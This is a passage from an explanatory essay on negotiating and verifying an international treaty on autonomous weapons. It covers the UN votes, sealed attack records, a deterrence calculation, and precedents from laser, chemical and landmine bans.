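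Supporters of a treaty were divided as well. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument". Switzerland had said in September that it wanted a binding instrument but was open to a mixture. Panama doubted that further talks without a mandate to negotiate were worth the cost, and proposed cutting them to five days if states merely renewed the old mandate. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the last hours of the conference because they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

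### Votes in New York and a treaty made elsewhere

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are non-binding recommendations. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted the first one in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports a vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, on a 2024 resolution. That resolution led to talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the CCW.

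The 2025 vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States voted against, after supporting the two earlier resolutions. A further resolution in 2026 won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has stayed fairly steady at about five-sixths of the UN's members.

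Those votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions mostly called for more talks. At the midpoint of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. They included 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW, a narrow majority.

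Human Rights Watch (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the states that abstained in 2024, along with China, India, Israel and Turkey. Countries near Russia have particular reason to fear a rule that they would follow and Russia would not.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW. There are two precedents. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. States negotiated the landmine treaty outside the UN altogether. Canada invited willing governments to start work in October 1996, and they signed the treaty 14 months later.

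Before the November conference, several governments opposed moving the talks to another forum. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, which is unsurprising because it can veto decisions in the CCW. But South Africa, which wanted a treaty, also warned against moving the talks, because competing forums might deepen divisions. South Korea said that any process needed all the major states. Panama mentioned Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a special conference on a new protocol, but the participants would probably still need consensus to adopt anything.

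A treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel would not directly restrict the weapons those states use. It could still bind the countries that make parts for them, and it could set a standard that states outside it find awkward to ignore. Supporters should not count on this. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has many members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it.

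### One drone, two programs

Suppose an inspector visits a drone unit and finds a quadcopter with a camera, a radio and a small computer. The army says that its software draws a square around a truck and waits for the pilot to accept the target. Another version of the software accepts the target without waiting for the pilot. Both versions run on the same hardware and share nearly all of their code, and a technician can replace one with the other in the minutes it takes to copy a file. The inspector could therefore read all the code and still not know which version the drone will run the next day.

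Nuclear treaties are easier to verify, because states can count missile silos and bombers by satellite, and an army cannot build a silo in minutes. The expert group's definition makes rules on autonomous weapons even harder to verify, because it covers any drone with an autonomous mode, and that mode may exist only in a file on a laptop.

This is also a problem for honest armies. If an enemy accuses them of letting drones choose their own targets, they can show that a pilot was available but not that the pilot made the choice. Two sides that both follow the rules may therefore suspect each other of cheating.

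Some weapons would be easier to classify. A munition with no radio receiver or optical fibre cannot receive a pilot's commands, so if it searches for a target after launch, it does so autonomously. Five operators who launch 500 drones cannot give each target much attention. A drone that keeps attacking through heavy jamming is harder to classify, because its pilot may have chosen the target before the link failed.

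### Records, inspections, exports and wreckage

Mark Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control without handing over military secrets in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 working paper for the robot arms control group ICRAC. An army would seal a record of each attack at the time and open it only if someone later challenged the attack. In outline, it would work like this:

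1. The control station saves what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave, and when.
2. A program converts the file into a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of the file. Changing one pixel of the video produces a completely different string.
3. The army sends the hash to an international body and keeps the file.
4. If someone challenges the attack, the army shows the file to investigators, who calculate the hash again. If the two strings match, nobody has altered the file since the army submitted the hash.

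The sealed record would stop an army from inventing an approval months after an attack that killed the wrong people. If investigators found wreckage from an attack with no matching record, that would itself be evidence of a breach. But an army could stage approvals in advance by having an operator press a button whenever a light comes on, and the record would then show human approval for every attack. It would at least also show how long each approval took, so investigators could see if the operator had approved every attack in two seconds.

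Other measures would catch different breaches and expose different secrets.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed records | Approvals invented afterwards; attacks with no record | Staged or thoughtless approvals | Little until someone opens a file, then the quality of the sensors and the army's tactics |
| Inspections of factories and bases | Weapons built without any means of human control; undeclared production | Software installed after the visit | Designs, source code and the classifier's weaknesses |
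| Export controls | Large sales of finished weapons and specialised parts | Ordinary computers, cameras and free software | Who buys what, but little about how they fight |
| Investigation after an attack | Autonomous software left in wreckage; attacks of a kind no pilot could have steered | Weapons that burn, encrypt or erase their memory | The weapon's design, and how well investigators can read it |

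Armies would resist source code inspection more than any other measure, with good reason. An inspector who learned that a classifier fails on vehicles with tyres on top could tell the enemy. Inspectors could instead run agreed tests on the weapon without seeing the code, but they would learn only how that version behaved during the tests.

Export controls work better for large munitions than for small drones. Few countries make munitions like the Harpy, and a buyer cannot easily hide a fleet of them. Small drones like the Russian Molniya use ordinary computer modules, which are much harder to keep from an army. Russia obtained the Molniya's module even though American rules bar such sales. Strict controls would burden many civilian users, and a few thousand modules would probably still get through.

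Ukraine's examination of the Molniya wreckage is the best evidence that investigators can detect autonomous attacks, but it depended on the files being unencrypted. Russia can easily encrypt such files in future, so a treaty could require every weapon to carry a readable record. A state planning to cheat would ignore the requirement, but a weapon that wiped its memory would then be a breach of the treaty, even if nobody could show what its software had done.

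### When cheating pays

A simple calculation shows how good detection has to be. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *P* the penalty if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. A state that cares about nothing else will cheat if

*G* > *p* × *P*.

Suppose a government would gain 8 from cheating and the penalty is 50, measured in the same units. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, the expected penalty is 5, so the government is better off cheating. At 20 percent, the expected penalty is 10, which is more than the gain. The expected penalty equals the gain at 16 percent (8/50), so the chance of detection must be higher than that to deter cheating. Inspectors do not need to catch most breaches if the penalty is large enough.

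Sealed records might reach that level with very few checks. If an army makes 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without the required approval, and auditors open four records at random, the chance that at least one comes from an unapproved attack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. With 20 records, it is about 64 percent. These figures assume that the army submits a record for every attack, that an opened record reveals the breach, and, least realistically, that a state at war would let anyone choose which records to open.

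The penalty is the weaker part of the calculation because other states have to agree to impose it, and Russia, China and the United States can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. If other states punish only a quarter of the breaches they prove, the expected penalty for a proven breach falls from 50 to 12.5, and the probability of detection must exceed 64 percent to deter a breach. If they punish fewer than 16 percent, even certain detection would not deter a state from breaking the rules.

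The formula also leaves out reciprocity. Suppose cheating brings the same gain of 8, but the enemy then copies the software, leaving each side worse off by 1 a month than if neither had cheated. Eight months after the enemy copies it, the gain is gone, and in a longer war the cheater ends up worse off, even though nobody has proved a violation or imposed a penalty. Software spreads quickly, so an advantage from cheating may not last. But reciprocity can also undermine a rule. A government that believes the enemy is already cheating has a reason to cheat too, and this belief is hard to disprove if nobody can verify compliance.

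Reputation also matters, but more to some governments than to others. A government that depends on allies, foreign suppliers and a critical press may lose much more from exposure than from any formal penalty, while a heavily sanctioned government has less to lose. A treaty may therefore restrain Germany even if a violation has only a 5 percent chance of being detected, but fail to restrain Russia even if the chance is 50 percent.

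### Lasers, gas and mines

The closest precedent within the CCW is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It banned a weapon before armies had fielded it widely, it has no inspectors, and it covers equipment that, like a drone, can be hard to classify as permitted or banned. A laser that dazzles a soldier a kilometre away may blind one much nearer, so the protocol bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Before the ban, several armies had been developing such lasers, and a Chinese company had offered one for sale. There is no good evidence that any army has since adopted them as a standard weapon.

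The protocol banning blinding lasers shows that states can follow a rule nobody verifies, but armies gave up very little by accepting it. They had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, and they could still use lasers for aiming, measuring distance and dazzling. A drone that can finish its attack despite jamming is far more useful to an army in Ukraine than a blinding laser would be.

Chemical weapons show what inspection can achieve when a weapon is a physical substance. By 2023 states had destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents under international supervision. A chemical arsenal requires factories, precursors and storage, and an attack leaves traces in soil and blood. International investigators concluded that Syria's government had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the convention's members did not suspend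 Syria's voting rights until 2021. The penalty was small even though the chance of detection was high. Autonomous weapons would be harder to police because the physical damage from an explosion is the same whether or not a person approved the strike.

The threat of retaliation restrained the use of gas before there were any inspectors, but a ban that depends on this threat protects strong states better than weak ones. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas, and many states joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind. Germany and Britain both held large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to retaliate. Iraq later used gas extensively against Iran, which could not retaliate on the same scale.

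The landmine treaty is the main precedent for making a weapons treaty without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and they destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The treaty also influenced the United States, which almost entirely stopped laying antipersonnel mines. In 2024, however, the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty.

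In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Their withdrawal shows that states can leave a binding treaty when they feel threatened by a neighbour that is not bound by it. Four of the five had also abstained on the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons.

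The withdrawals also show that the rule had an effect. The five governments debated withdrawal in their parliaments, gave formal notice and waited six months for it to take effect. They could have bought mines in secret, since the treaty relies mostly on states' own reports. Because they acted openly, their neighbours knew of the change and had time to respond.

### Rules that nobody can check

The best argument for a rule on autonomous weapons that cannot be verified is that most of the law of war cannot be verified either. Inspectors do not follow every infantry platoon, and soldiers sometimes shoot prisoners without anyone finding out, but hardly anybody thinks armies should drop the rule against it. The rule shapes training and orders, gives soldiers grounds to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and lets courts convict when evidence emerges.

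A rule on autonomous weapons would affect organisations in a similar way. An army cannot use such weapons on a large scale without engineers, manuals, training courses and contracts. In a country that has banned them, lawyers would object to the contract, companies would worry about prosecution, and any of several hundred people could go to a newspaper. An army could hardly hide violations for a year, even if one unit could do so for a week. The rule would also provide a standard for judging evidence. The Molniya's code shows how Russia attacked the petrol station, but without an agreed limit it doesn't show that attacking autonomously was a breach.

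However, these pressures work mainly in open societies, which is the best argument against such rules. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had ended its own programme. A similar ban on autonomous weapons might restrain countries with a free press but not their enemies.

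Jamming could put an army that follows the rules at a large disadvantage. Suppose two armies each launch 100 drones, and jamming cuts the link to 70 of them before impact. If one army follows a rule that a pilot must be able to intervene until the end, it can complete at most 30 attacks. If the other breaks the rule by letting its drones attack without a link, and loses 10 to other causes, it completes 90. A government fighting for survival would not accept that disadvantage to protect its reputation.

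However, the size of the disadvantage depends on the rule. If the rule lets software finish an attack on a target that a pilot has chosen, the honest army loses only the drones whose links fail before the pilot chooses. If 20 drones lose their links that early, the honest army completes 80 attacks to the cheater's 90. This is a modest military disadvantage, and a person has still judged every target the honest army attacks.

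An army would benefit from some rules even if its enemy ignored them. Keeping a classifier's weights unchanged during flight makes the army's own weapons more predictable, and keeping records helps commanders learn from mistakes. An army may also lose little by not letting drones hunt for people in towns, because drones that attack its own side's civilians, or people trying to surrender, are of little use to it. States can adopt such rules even if they have no way to verify that others follow them. They have good reason to be more careful about banning autonomous attacks on vehicles at the front, because an army that obeyed the ban could lose a great deal if its enemy did not.

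Negotiators could reduce that risk by specifying what a state may do if its enemy breaks the treaty. The landmine treaty is poorly designed for this when a country is under attack, because the country cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and several members objected. A treaty on autonomous weapons could instead let a state suspend particular limits on attacking military vehicles after publishing evidence of an enemy's breach, while keeping the rules that protect civilians in force.
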